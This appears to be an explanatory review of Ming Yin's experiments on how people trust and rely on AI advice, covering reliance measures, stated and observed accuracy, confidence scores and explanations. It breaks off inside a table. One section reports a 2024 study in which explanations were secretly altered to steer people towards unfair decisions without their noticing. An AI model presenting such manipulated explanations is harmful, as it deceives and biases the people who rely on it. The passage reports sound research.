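# Ming Yin's research on trust and reliance in AI-assisted decision-making

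## Reliance on AI advice and how it is measured

Ming Yin is a computer scientist at Purdue University who studies when people follow advice from artificial intelligence and whether they follow it at the right times. She received her doctorate from Harvard in 2017, spent the next year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, and joined Purdue in autumn 2018, according to Purdue University's page *Ming Yin*. Her group mainly runs randomized online experiments in which people make decisions with the help of an AI while the researchers vary the advice or how it is presented.

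In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI model gives a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. For example, researchers have trained models to help dermatologists identify skin cancer, and child welfare workers have used predictive models to identify the children most at risk. This arrangement keeps a human in control. People also hope it will produce complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together decide better than either does alone, but often it doesn't. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which the pair did worse than the AI by itself. In such a study, people's rejections of the advice must have hurt their decisions more than they helped.

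Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure by asking. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following the AI's recommendation. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Someone may also trust a system highly just because its answers match their own. Yin's early work uses "trust" for both attitude and behaviour. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) call it "trust" when people follow a model's predictions, and they also ask people to rate their trust from one to ten. Below, "reliance" refers to following the predictions and "trust" refers only to the rating.

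### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

When Yin's 2019 paper appeared, two published findings seemed to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true outcomes, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

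People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though the human forecasts contained 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90 to 97 percent more in a second task about airline passengers. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both kinds of forecast saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human err, usually by more, lowered confidence in the human in only one.

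Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference, with people relying more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. They kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the true figure was 164), and guessed again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers measured weight on advice, which is the distance a person's guess moves divided by the distance between the first guess and the advice, so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. It averaged 0.45 for advice labeled as algorithmic and 0.30 for advice labeled as human. The same pattern appeared when people forecast song rankings and romantic attraction. The preference weakened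 when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people for an all-or-nothing choice, and the aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm make errors. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates, mostly without showing them a track record. They also note that people in the control groups of the 2015 studies chose the algorithm more often than the human, although later writers cite those studies as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

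In two meta-analyses from 2025, the answer also depends on context. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (a standardized difference of −0.21), which they attribute partly to how researchers study the question. Qin, Lu and colleagues analysed more than 160 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, according to MIT Sloan's summary, *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*.

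More reliance was better in the 2015 studies and in the weight-guessing task, because the statistical model beat the forecasters in every study and the advice about the photograph was one pound off. The task is harder when an AI is right in most cases but not all, because the person has to decide whether to follow each recommendation.

### First decision, advice, final decision

Many experiments by Yin and others use a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant studies a case and gives an answer, then sees the AI's recommendation and either keeps the answer or changes it. In the 2019 experiments on accuracy, participants predicted whether one person on a speed date wanted to see the other again.

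The first answer matters because it separates influence from coincidence. If a person ends up agreeing with the AI, only the first answer shows whether the advice changed anything. Yin and colleagues defined two measures on this basis:

- **Agreement fraction:** the share of all cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's.
- **Switch fraction:** among the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, the share in which they changed to its answer.

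Asking people for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction together with the question, and another made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the people who predicted first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Results from the three-step procedure may therefore not apply exactly to software that shows its recommendation immediately.

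Both fractions describe how much people rely on the AI. Three other terms also account for whether the AI is right. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 20 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right on 16. Two people, Ana and Ben, each initially disagree with it on eight cases. Because there are only two possible answers, one side must be right in each disagreement, and here the AI is right on six and the person on two. On the other twelve cases, the person and the AI agree, and they are right on ten. Without advice, Ana and Ben would each get 12 right.

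Each now switches to the AI's answer on three of the eight disputed cases, so both have a switch fraction of 3/8. Adding those three to the twelve original agreements gives both an agreement fraction of 15/20. Ana switches only where the AI is right and finishes with 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 correct answers. Ben switches on two cases where the AI is right and one where it is wrong, and finishes with 10 + 2 + 1 = 13.

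| | Ana | Ben | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 3/8 | 3/8 | 8/8 |
| Agreement fraction | 15/20 | 15/20 | 20/20 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Correct final decisions | 15 | 13 | 16 |

Ana and Ben score the same on both fractions, so measuring how much people rely on the AI does not show how well they rely on it. The agreement fraction is also flawed because a person who ignored the AI completely would still score 12/20.

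The last column also shows a problem with the error counts. Someone who always follows the AI over-relies at every opportunity but still does better than both Ana and Ben. Ana never switches to a wrong answer, but she falls behind because she rejects good advice three times.

In two of the four cases where the AI is wrong, Ana had made the same mistake before she saw its advice, but these cases still count in the table as following wrong advice. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that exclude such cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ana scores 3/6 on the first measure and 2/2 on the second,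 while Ben scores 2/6 and 1/2.

### Separating how often from how well

Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Under that definition, whether a decision was appropriate depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, which the person could not know when deciding. The definition also treats all mistakes alike, whether the AI was slightly or far more likely than the person to be correct. And it can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same person. Ana and Ben both do better than they would alone and worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet Ben also accepts three of the AI's four mistakes, each of which counts as over-reliance.

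Their alternative begins with the reliance level, the probability that a person follows the AI given that the two first disagreed. In the example this is the switch fraction, 3/8. They then compare the person's score with what an ideal decision-maker could get from the same two sources. Four scores are needed:

- **R₀, the baseline:** the better of the AI alone and the person alone. Here it is 16.
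- **R, the benchmark:** the score from choosing between the person's answer and the AI's as well as the available information allows. If that information always reveals who is right, R is 18, because on two cases both are wrong.
- **Rₘ:** the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. Three perfectly placed switches give 15.
- **B:** the score the person actually got.

Two losses follow, each as a share of the gain that combining the sources could bring:

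reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Ana and Ben have the same reliance loss, (18 − 15) / 2 = 1.5, which exceeds 1 because they score below the baseline. Ana's discrimination loss is 0 and Ben's is (15 − 13) / 2 = 1. So Ana only needs to follow the AI more often, and learning how accurate it is might be enough. Ben also needs help telling its good advice from its bad.

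The conclusions depend heavily on the benchmark, R. If nothing in the case material showed whether the person or the AI was right when they disagreed, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time. R would then fall to 16, and complementarity would be impossible. A person following that policy would still accept four wrong recommendations, which counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. In real experiments, researchers have to estimate R. For their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the collected data as the complete truth, which sets the benchmark too high, and they checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together.

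They applied the method to earlier experiments, including one in which Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. The AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal combination of the two barely improved on the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues used law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants working with the AI did better than either alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, as Bansal's team had suspected, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong cases, so a warning to trust the AI less would have helped them little.

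Guo and colleagues note that the framework has limits. It assumes a choice between two answers, but a person estimating a house price can settle on a figure in between. Discrimination loss also combines two failures, misjudging the AI and misjudging oneself, which probably need different remedies.

### What researchers measure now

Researchers still measure reliance inconsistently. In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments, four of them co-authored by Yin. Ten judge final decisions by whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Another ten use the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assess whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Sixteen of the 22 also report plain accuracy, eight report the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis stress that neither fraction shows whether the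 reliance was appropriate. These counts probably make the field's practice look better than it is, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

The term "over-reliance" can refer to different measures. In one table of the review, it covers every final decision that matches wrong advice, which gives Ana two cases and Ben three. The formula in the review's appendix counts only correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones and divides by all initial disagreements, which gives Ana a score of 0 and Ben 1/8. Over-reliance rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers counted the same cases and divided by the same total.

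The experiments vary less in design than in how they measure reliance. Of the 22 experiments, 20 asked participants for an initial decision before showing them the advice, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks), and seven simulated the AI. Most studied one-off interactions, so they show little about how reliance develops as people get used to a system. Researchers have also mostly used classification tasks with a known right answer. Every measure above that separates good reliance from bad requires such an answer, but much of what people now ask generative AI for, such as a draft or a plan, doesn't have one.

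## 2019 to 2022: how accuracy, confidence and agreement affect trust

All that people know about an AI model's quality is often its stated accuracy, the share of test cases it got right before it was put to use. Those test cases may be quite different from the ones users face. As people use the model, they can also learn its observed accuracy, which is how often it is right on their own cases. Yin and colleagues ran three experiments to find out how much each figure affects reliance, and whether stated accuracy still matters after people have seen the model perform.

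### The speed-dating experiments

The material came from real speed dates, after which each dater said whether they wanted to see the other person again. Predicting that answer takes no special expertise, and dating websites already use models for similar purposes. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data and recruited American crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of 40 dates, a worker read a profile that included the dater's ratings of the other person, predicted the dater's answer, then saw the model's prediction and predicted again.

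Participants never learned whether a particular prediction was right. After 20 cases, a screen showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's. "Observed accuracy" in these experiments is therefore a score participants were shown rather than one they worked out case by case.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people were told either nothing about the model's accuracy or that it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent. The figures were true because the team had built four models that reached them on 500 test cases but made identical predictions on the 40 dates in the experiment. Everyone's feedback screen showed that the model was 80 percent accurate, so the stated figure was the only thing about the model that differed between groups.

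During the first 20 cases, people who were told the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it more than people who were told 60 or 70 percent or given no figure. The researchers measured the size of this effect with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in an outcome that is associated with one factor. For the switch fraction, η² was 0.061, so stated accuracy accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation between participants. After the feedback screen, it fell to 0.014. η² also fell for the agreement fraction (from 0.036 to 0.007) and the trust ratings (from 0.049 to 0.008). All these effects remained statistically significant, so feedback weakened the influence of stated accuracy but did not eliminate it.

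Some participants could also earn 10 cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50. The bonus had no detectable effect on reliance or trust. That makes it less likely that people were not trying, but the stakes were still far lower than in a medical decision.

### When the model does worse or better than promised

The second experiment (757 people) replaced the observed accuracy of 80 percent, which had been an arbitrary choice, with 55 percent for some participants and 100 percent for others. Within each group, half were told that the model's accuracy was 60 percent and half were told it was 90 percent. Before feedback, the higher stated accuracy increased reliance in both groups. After feedback, it still increased reliance among people who had seen 100 percent accuracy, but the difference was no longer significant among those who had seen 55 percent.

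This design could not measure the effect of observed accuracy, because the 55 and 100 percent conditions used different dates. The third experiment (1,042 people) fixed this by having the model score 55, 80 or 100 percent on the first 20 cases and then make the same predictions for everyone on the last 20. People who had seen a higher score followed the model more, whether they had been told its accuracy was 50 or 90 percent. The stated figure still mattered after feedback, even for people who had seen the model score 55 percent, which seems to contradict the second experiment.

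Yin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the size of the gap between the stated accuracies, which was 40 points in the third experiment and 30 in the second. A weak effect could therefore show up in the third and go undetected in the second. Group size can't explain the difference, since both experiments averaged between 170 and 190 people per group. The explanation is still a conjecture, because nobody tested 50, 60 and 90 percent in the same experiment. If it is right, a model's stated accuracy still influences people a little after they see the model perform badly.

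### What people compare the model with

The researchers then looked at how individuals changed after seeing the feedback screen. They considered three comparisons that people might make:

- **Stated and observed:** people rely on the model more if it did better than promised, and less if it did worse.
- **Self and stated:** people rely on it more if its stated accuracy is higher than their own score.
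- **Self and observed:** people rely on it more if its observed accuracy is higher than their own score.

The agreement fraction rose in all ten groups of the first experiment, including those that had heard the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate and then saw it reach only 80. If people compared stated with observed accuracy, these groups should have relied on the model less after seeing its performance.

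To test whether people compared their own score with the model's stated accuracy or its observed accuracy, the researchers looked at people whose score fell between the two. Someone who scored 70 percent with a model that had a stated accuracy of 60 percent and an observed accuracy of 80 percent should rely on it less if they judge it by the stated figure, and more if they judge it by the observed one. In the groups with a stated accuracy of 60 percent, 146 people had scores in this range. Their switch fraction rose by 0.15 without bonuses and by 0.11 with them.

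The remaining explanation is that participants compared their own score with the model's observed accuracy. This would also explain why reliance rose so widely, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model.

The second experiment had one exception. Some participants were told the model was 90 percent accurate, then saw it score 55 percent and did worse than that themselves. They should have relied on it more, but neither their reliance nor their trust ratings changed significantly. Yin and colleagues suggest that when a model falls far short of its stated accuracy, people can be less influenced by how its performance compares with their own.

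This part of the work was exploratory. Every participant saw a feedback screen, so some of the increase in reliance may come from getting used to the task. Too few people outperformed the model in the first experiment to establish that such people rely on it less, although the data from the second experiment are mostly consistent with that.

The practical proposal is to have people make predictions on their own before they use a model, so that they know how good their own predictions are. This only works if they also learn their scores.

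Yin and colleagues caution that their participants were laypeople who made low-stakes predictions over a short period. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a model's accuracy on a few cases. A model that is right 80 percent of the time in the long run will score 70 percent or less on about one in five sets of 20 cases. People who put so much weight on observed accuracy could give up on a good model because of an unlucky start.

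### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

People often have no measure of a model's accuracy. A college never learns how a rejected applicant would have done, and a long-term investment takes years to pay off. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people without this information judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure.

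The researchers first ran a pilot study to find speed-dating cases where people were confident and at least 80 percent gave the same answer. They chose 20 of these, including six where the popular answer was wrong. In the main experiment, 301 new participants worked through the 20 cases with one of three models, which gave the popular answer on 40, 70 or 100 percent of them. All three models were right on exactly 14 cases, because the researchers made each model disagree with as many correct popular answers as wrong ones. Participants received no feedback. They then judged ten cases of a kind that had left people in the pilot unsure, and all three models made the same predictions on these.

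People followed the model more on these ten cases if its earlier predictions had matched theirs more often. The switch fraction differed by about half a standard deviation between the lowest and highest levels of agreement. Reliance tended to rise with agreement whether the model's prediction was right or wrong. Participants who had experienced more agreement also thought the model was more accurate and competent, although its accuracy was the same.

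Judging a model this way works if people are nearly always right when they feel sure. The six cases where the popular answer was wrong show what happens when they aren't. The table compares two of the models for a person who always gives the popular answer.

| | Model that agreed on all 20 cases | Model that agreed on 8 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the person is right (14 cases) | 14 | 8 |
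| Right where the person is wrong (6 cases) | 0 | 6 |
| Total right | 14 | 14 |
| Cases where the person or the model is right | 14 | 20 |

The model that always agreed with the person repeated all six of their mistakes, so it could not have improved their answers. The model that agreed least corrected all six, which gave it by far the most potential to complement the person, but people relied on it least. Someone who is confidently wrong therefore tends to over-rely on a model that shares their errors and under-rely on one that could fix them.

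A second experiment, with 466 people, added a screen that gave the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases as 50 or 80 percent. Reliance then depended on that score, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. Among people who saw 80 percent, those who had disagreed with the model more often tended to follow it slightly more, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagreed with a model that turned out to be accurate may conclude that they are bad at the task. This resembles how people compared themselves with the model in the 2019 experiments, except that here they had to guess their own score.

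In a third experiment, without feedback, Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement on cases people felt sure about reduced their reliance on the model only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. A novice who is mostly unsure when agreeing with the model might therefore fail to treat such disagreement as a warning sign. The evidence is weaker than in the other two experiments, because the groups ended up with different levels of agreement and the researchers had to exclude 94 of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

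*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), an independent test, found that agreement had a much smaller effect. In the study, 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. The algorithm matched each participant's answers on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. This had virtually no effect on how often participants agreed with the algorithm in a later set of cases. More agreement made people more confident in their own predictions, but only if they had not learned the true outcomes.

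Differences between the two studies may explain this. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were likely to be unsure, while Lu and Yin's first experiment used cases where people felt certain. Fogliato and colleagues also gave participants information about the algorithm's performance by telling them it was well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. So people may judge a model by whether it agrees with them only when they are confident in their own judgments and don't know how good the model is.

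### Confidence in each prediction

Accuracy is an average, but a person deciding on one case would rather know how likely the model is to be right on that case. Many models estimate this with a confidence score. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed 1,224 people both accuracy and confidence in the speed-dating task. Participants saw confidence scores that were all low (0.5 to 0.8) or all high (0.8 to 1), a stated accuracy of 60 or 90 percent, and, after 20 cases, an observed accuracy of 55 or 95 percent. After each case, they estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be correct.

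Rechkemmer and Yin report the following values of η² for the 20 cases after feedback:

| Outcome | Observed accuracy | Stated accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.126 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Trust rating | 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Belief that the predictions are correct | 0.044 | 0.018 | 0.071 |

Participants thought predictions with high confidence scores were more likely to be correct, but they did not follow them noticeably more often. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on what they did. Its effect was larger than that of stated accuracy probably in part because it varied more, by 40 points rather than 30. Stated accuracy had a small effect on switching, close to the 0.014 found in 2019. This effect was stronger when observed accuracy was high, as in the second 2019 experiment.

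Rechkemmer and Yin offer two explanations for the split between belief and behaviour. People may treat accuracy as a fact but confidence as an estimate. They may also have used the confidence score as a starting point for their own estimate, because both ran from 0 to 1.

Each participant saw only low confidence scores or only high ones, so the experiment compares a model whose confidence is generally low with one whose confidence is generally high. It doesn't show that people ignore confidence scores in general. Rechkemmer and Yin cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people relied on a model more in the cases where its confidence was higher, and the two results are compatible. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, for only one of the four models behind the predictions did the scores correlate significantly with correctness over the 40 cases, so most participants lost little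 by disregarding them.

### Skin lesions in 2026

Yin's experiments up to this point used the same speed-dating task. The preregistered study *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) separated expectations from experience in a medical setting. Its 418 participants in the UK viewed 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the result.

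Five groups received different introductions. The first saw no example predictions. The second saw examples in which the AI was confident, the third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's answer. Participants also received one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often and how the AI was wrong. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy but made no diagnosis, so the study measures trust and not reliance.

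The introductions made little difference. The only consistent contrast was that people who learned about the AI's limitations trusted it more than people who saw no examples (about 73 against 67 on a 100-point scale). Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration, the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance. For the trust ratings, the set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in this distance, and the introduction added 3 percent. They conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they hear beforehand.

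That comparison overstates the role of experience. Most of the performance benchmarks come from the same sets of cases, so the distance would vary between sets even if everybody gave identical ratings. The set of cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained a further 5.4 percent.

Calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. Participants never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. By contrast, in the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice to its accuracy within a few rounds.

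The skin-lesion study is consistent with the 2019 finding that advance information has a modest effect. It can't confirm that observed accuracy matters more, because its participants, unlike those in 2019, were never shown how the AI had scored on the cases they had judged.

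## 2021 to 2026: whether explanations help people judge AI advice

Even people who know a model's exact accuracy can't tell from it which recommendations are wrong. Many researchers hoped that if people also saw an explanation of why the model recommended something, they could follow the recommendation when the reasons were good and overrule it when they were bad. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four common types of explanation to test this.

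They judged each explanation by whether it improved people's understanding of the model, helped them notice when the model was uncertain, and supported calibrated trust. "Trust" again refers to behaviour, so calibrated trust corresponds to appropriate reliance. They call over-reliance "overtrust" and under-reliance "undertrust".

### Four explanations of one prediction

In an invented example, a model predicts whether defendants will re-offend within two years. It adds 0.3 points for each prior offence after the first and 0.05 for each year a defendant is under 35. It subtracts 0.05 for each year over 35, 0.4 for a misdemeanour charge and 0.3 for a clean juvenile record. If the total is above zero, it predicts that the defendant will re-offend. Carl, a defendant, is 23, has four prior offences and no juvenile record, and faces a misdemeanour charge. His total is 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.8,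 so the model predicts that he will re-offend.

| Type of explanation | What a person would see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Across all defendants, the model relies most on prior offences, then on age, the charge and the juvenile record |
| Feature contribution | For Carl: prior offences +0.9, age +0.6, misdemeanour charge −0.4, no juvenile record −0.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | Three past defendants similar to Carl, two of whom re-offended |
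| Counterfactual | With one prior offence instead of four, or at age 40 instead of 23, Carl would get the opposite prediction |

Of the four types of explanation, only feature importance gives no clue about uncertainty, because its ranking is the same for every defendant. The other three can show that a case is close, but people have to infer this themselves from contributions that nearly cancel out, neighbours who had different outcomes, or a tiny change that would reverse the prediction.

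Contributions and counterfactuals can also suggest that different features mattered. Age is the second-largest contribution to Carl's score, but if he were 35 and age added nothing, his total would still be 0.2 and the prediction would not change. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows more generally that a feature can have a large effect on a model's score without affecting the decision, and proposes counterfactuals as the better way to explain decisions. That argument is about which explanation describes a decision correctly, whereas Wang and Yin tested which ones help people use the advice.

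### The experiments on recidivism and forest cover

Wang and Yin ran one experiment on recidivism, with 782 participants, and another on forest cover, with 561. In the second, people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83 percent of participants said they knew more about recidivism than about forest cover.

Each participant worked through 32 cases. As in the 2019 experiments, they made one prediction before seeing the model's answer and another after. A control group saw the model's predictions without explanations, so the researchers could measure what explanations added. The model's confidence was high on some cases and low on others, which let the researchers check whether people noticed the difference. At the end, participants answered questions that tested their understanding of the model and rated how well they thought they understood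 it.

When people predicted forest cover, many of the explanations passed none of the three tests. Explanations helped more when people predicted recidivism, where feature contribution passed more of the tests than the other types did. Even there, counterfactual explanations did not appear to improve calibrated trust.

Carl's case suggests a possible reason. Someone with views about crime can compare them with the list of contributions, and might object that the model gives too much weight to Carl's age. The list also includes the facts that count against the prediction, which the counterfactual leaves out. Someone who knows nothing about forests has no views to compare with such a list, so they may learn little from it.

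But the experiments can't establish that knowledge made the difference. Wang and Yin assigned explanations at random, but people's expertise depended on the task. The recidivism and forest cover tasks also differ in the information people see, how predictable the outcome is, and how strongly people feel about it. The pilot measured only how much people believed they knew. In a stronger test, everyone would do the forest task, and a randomly chosen half would be taught about forests first.

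*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared retired police officers with lay users on the same predictive policing task. It gave them explanations as text, visuals, or a combination of the two. The combination increased the officers' trust but did not lead to better decisions, and no format helped people build appropriate trust. So professional experience doesn't guarantee that explanations will help.

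Wang and Yin added a third experiment and a more complex model in the 2022 journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Feature contribution again met more of the tests on the kind of task people knew more about. With four types of explanation and three tests, one type could have come out ahead by chance in a single experiment, but a repeated result is less likely to be chance. The new experiment also tested contributions that were approximate. They are exact for a model that simply adds up points, like Carl's, but software can only approximate them for a complex model. The approximation was evidently good enough to be of some use.

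Other researchers found less benefit, even on recidivism. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) compared people who had no AI, people who saw only its predictions, and people who also saw explanations. The predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanations had a meaningful effect. If explanations had improved people's reliance on the AI for these yes-or-no questions, accuracy should have gone up. The benefit of feature contribution may therefore depend on details of the model and how people see the explanation.

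### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general reason for such weak results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the recommendation is correct. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, and a person can know that without knowing whether the answer is right.

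Their main example is a maze. If an AI answers only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly check that the line never crosses a wall. People can then catch the AI's mistakes and solve only those mazes themselves, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. However, a faulty path doesn't prove that no other path exists.

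Whether people can use an explanation to verify an AI's answer depends on the task as well as the type of explanation. For example, if an AI says where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, a reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. But if the AI says a film review is positive and highlights a few words of praise, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

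Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They classify five as involving explanations that people could use to verify the answer, and all five showed complementarity. Three of the other 24 also showed it, but in those three, so did people who saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

This is a perfect split, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. A new experiment would be a better test, and they suggest one in which an AI advises people on which of three exits has the shortest path from the start of a maze. They predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit will produce complementarity, but drawing only the path to the AI's chosen exit won't, because people can't tell whether another exit is closer.

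The argument only partly explains Wang and Yin's results, because explanations helped people more on recidivism than on forest cover. If all that mattered was whether a correct answer exists to be checked, explanations should have helped no more on recidivism. The type of tree in a forest is already a fact, but nothing in Carl's file can confirm that he will re-offend, since that also depends on things that haven't happened yet.

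Fok and Weld have a partial answer. They treat verification as a matter of degree and say it requires knowledge of the task. Someone who knows a little about crime may spot a serious flaw in the model's reasons even if they can't confirm its prediction. Fok and Weld expect spotting such flaws to help only rarely, since the reasons given for a wrong prediction can be plausible and those given for a correct one can be bad.

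The argument also doesn't explain why contributions did better than counterfactuals. Fok and Weld list both of Wang and Yin's tasks but classify the explanations only as feature importance, which leaves out two of the four types. They also set a higher standard, complementarity, and leave aside effects on understanding and trust. Wang and Yin test whether people do better with an explanation than without one, so an explanation could pass all their tests without producing complementarity.

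### Altered explanations

Explanations can also change decisions without helping people verify the AI's advice. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained models to predict how people respond to an AI's recommendations and explanations. They then altered the explanations, but not the recommendations, to make a chosen decision more likely. The four tasks were predicting income, predicting recidivism, detecting bias in text, and detecting toxic language in text.

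In one experiment, the alterations were meant to make decisions unfair, for example by making people more likely to predict that Black defendants would re-offend and white defendants would not. In three of the four tasks, participants made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw ordinary explanations, on at least one of two measures of fairness. In another experiment, the alterations were meant to lead people to the answer most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose significantly in every task except toxicity detection, where people who saw ordinary explanations were already right more than 80 percent of the time.

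In both experiments, participants who saw the altered explanations rated them about the same as others rated the ordinary ones, including on transparency and usefulness. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything wrong. The ratings are indirect evidence for this, since each participant saw only one kind of explanation and couldn't compare the two. But they show that asking users whether an explanation seems useful is a poor way to detect manipulation.

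The helpful alterations did not make people better judges of the advice either. Software combined human and AI judgments to select an answer, and the altered explanations then steered people towards it. These explanations no longer had to reflect how the AI had reached its recommendation. If the selected answer was wrong, people would be no better able to notice than before.

### Explanations written by language models

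A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which people can in principle check one by one. But long explanations take effort to follow. In *Graphionale* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues, again including Yin, tested whether diagrams help.

Their software turns a language model's reasoning into an argument map. Each box contains a shortened statement, and coloured lines show which statements support or contradict others. People can open and close branches, and point at a box to read its full statement. In the experiment, some participants used the map and the others read the same statements as text with headings and bullet points. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment doesn't test whether either format is better than no explanation.

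The 204 participants solved either word puzzles or picture puzzles. One word puzzle was to work out when someone could have gone to the park, given where else that person had been that day. In the picture puzzles, participants had to complete a pattern of shapes. For each of 15 questions, they gave an answer, saw the explanation, and could then change their answer. Five of the explanations argued for a wrong answer.

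The table shows how the results with diagrams differed from those with text. The first four rows are in percentage points and the last is in points on a rating scale. The questions had more than two possible answers, so people could reject a wrong explanation and still choose another wrong answer. Correcting an error is therefore a separate measure from rejecting a wrong explanation.

| | Word puzzles | Picture puzzles |
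|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong explanation | −14 | no significant difference |
| Rejected a correct explanation | no significant difference | +19 |
| Corrected the AI's error | +13 | −23 |
| Appropriate reliance on all questions | no significant difference | −17 |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |

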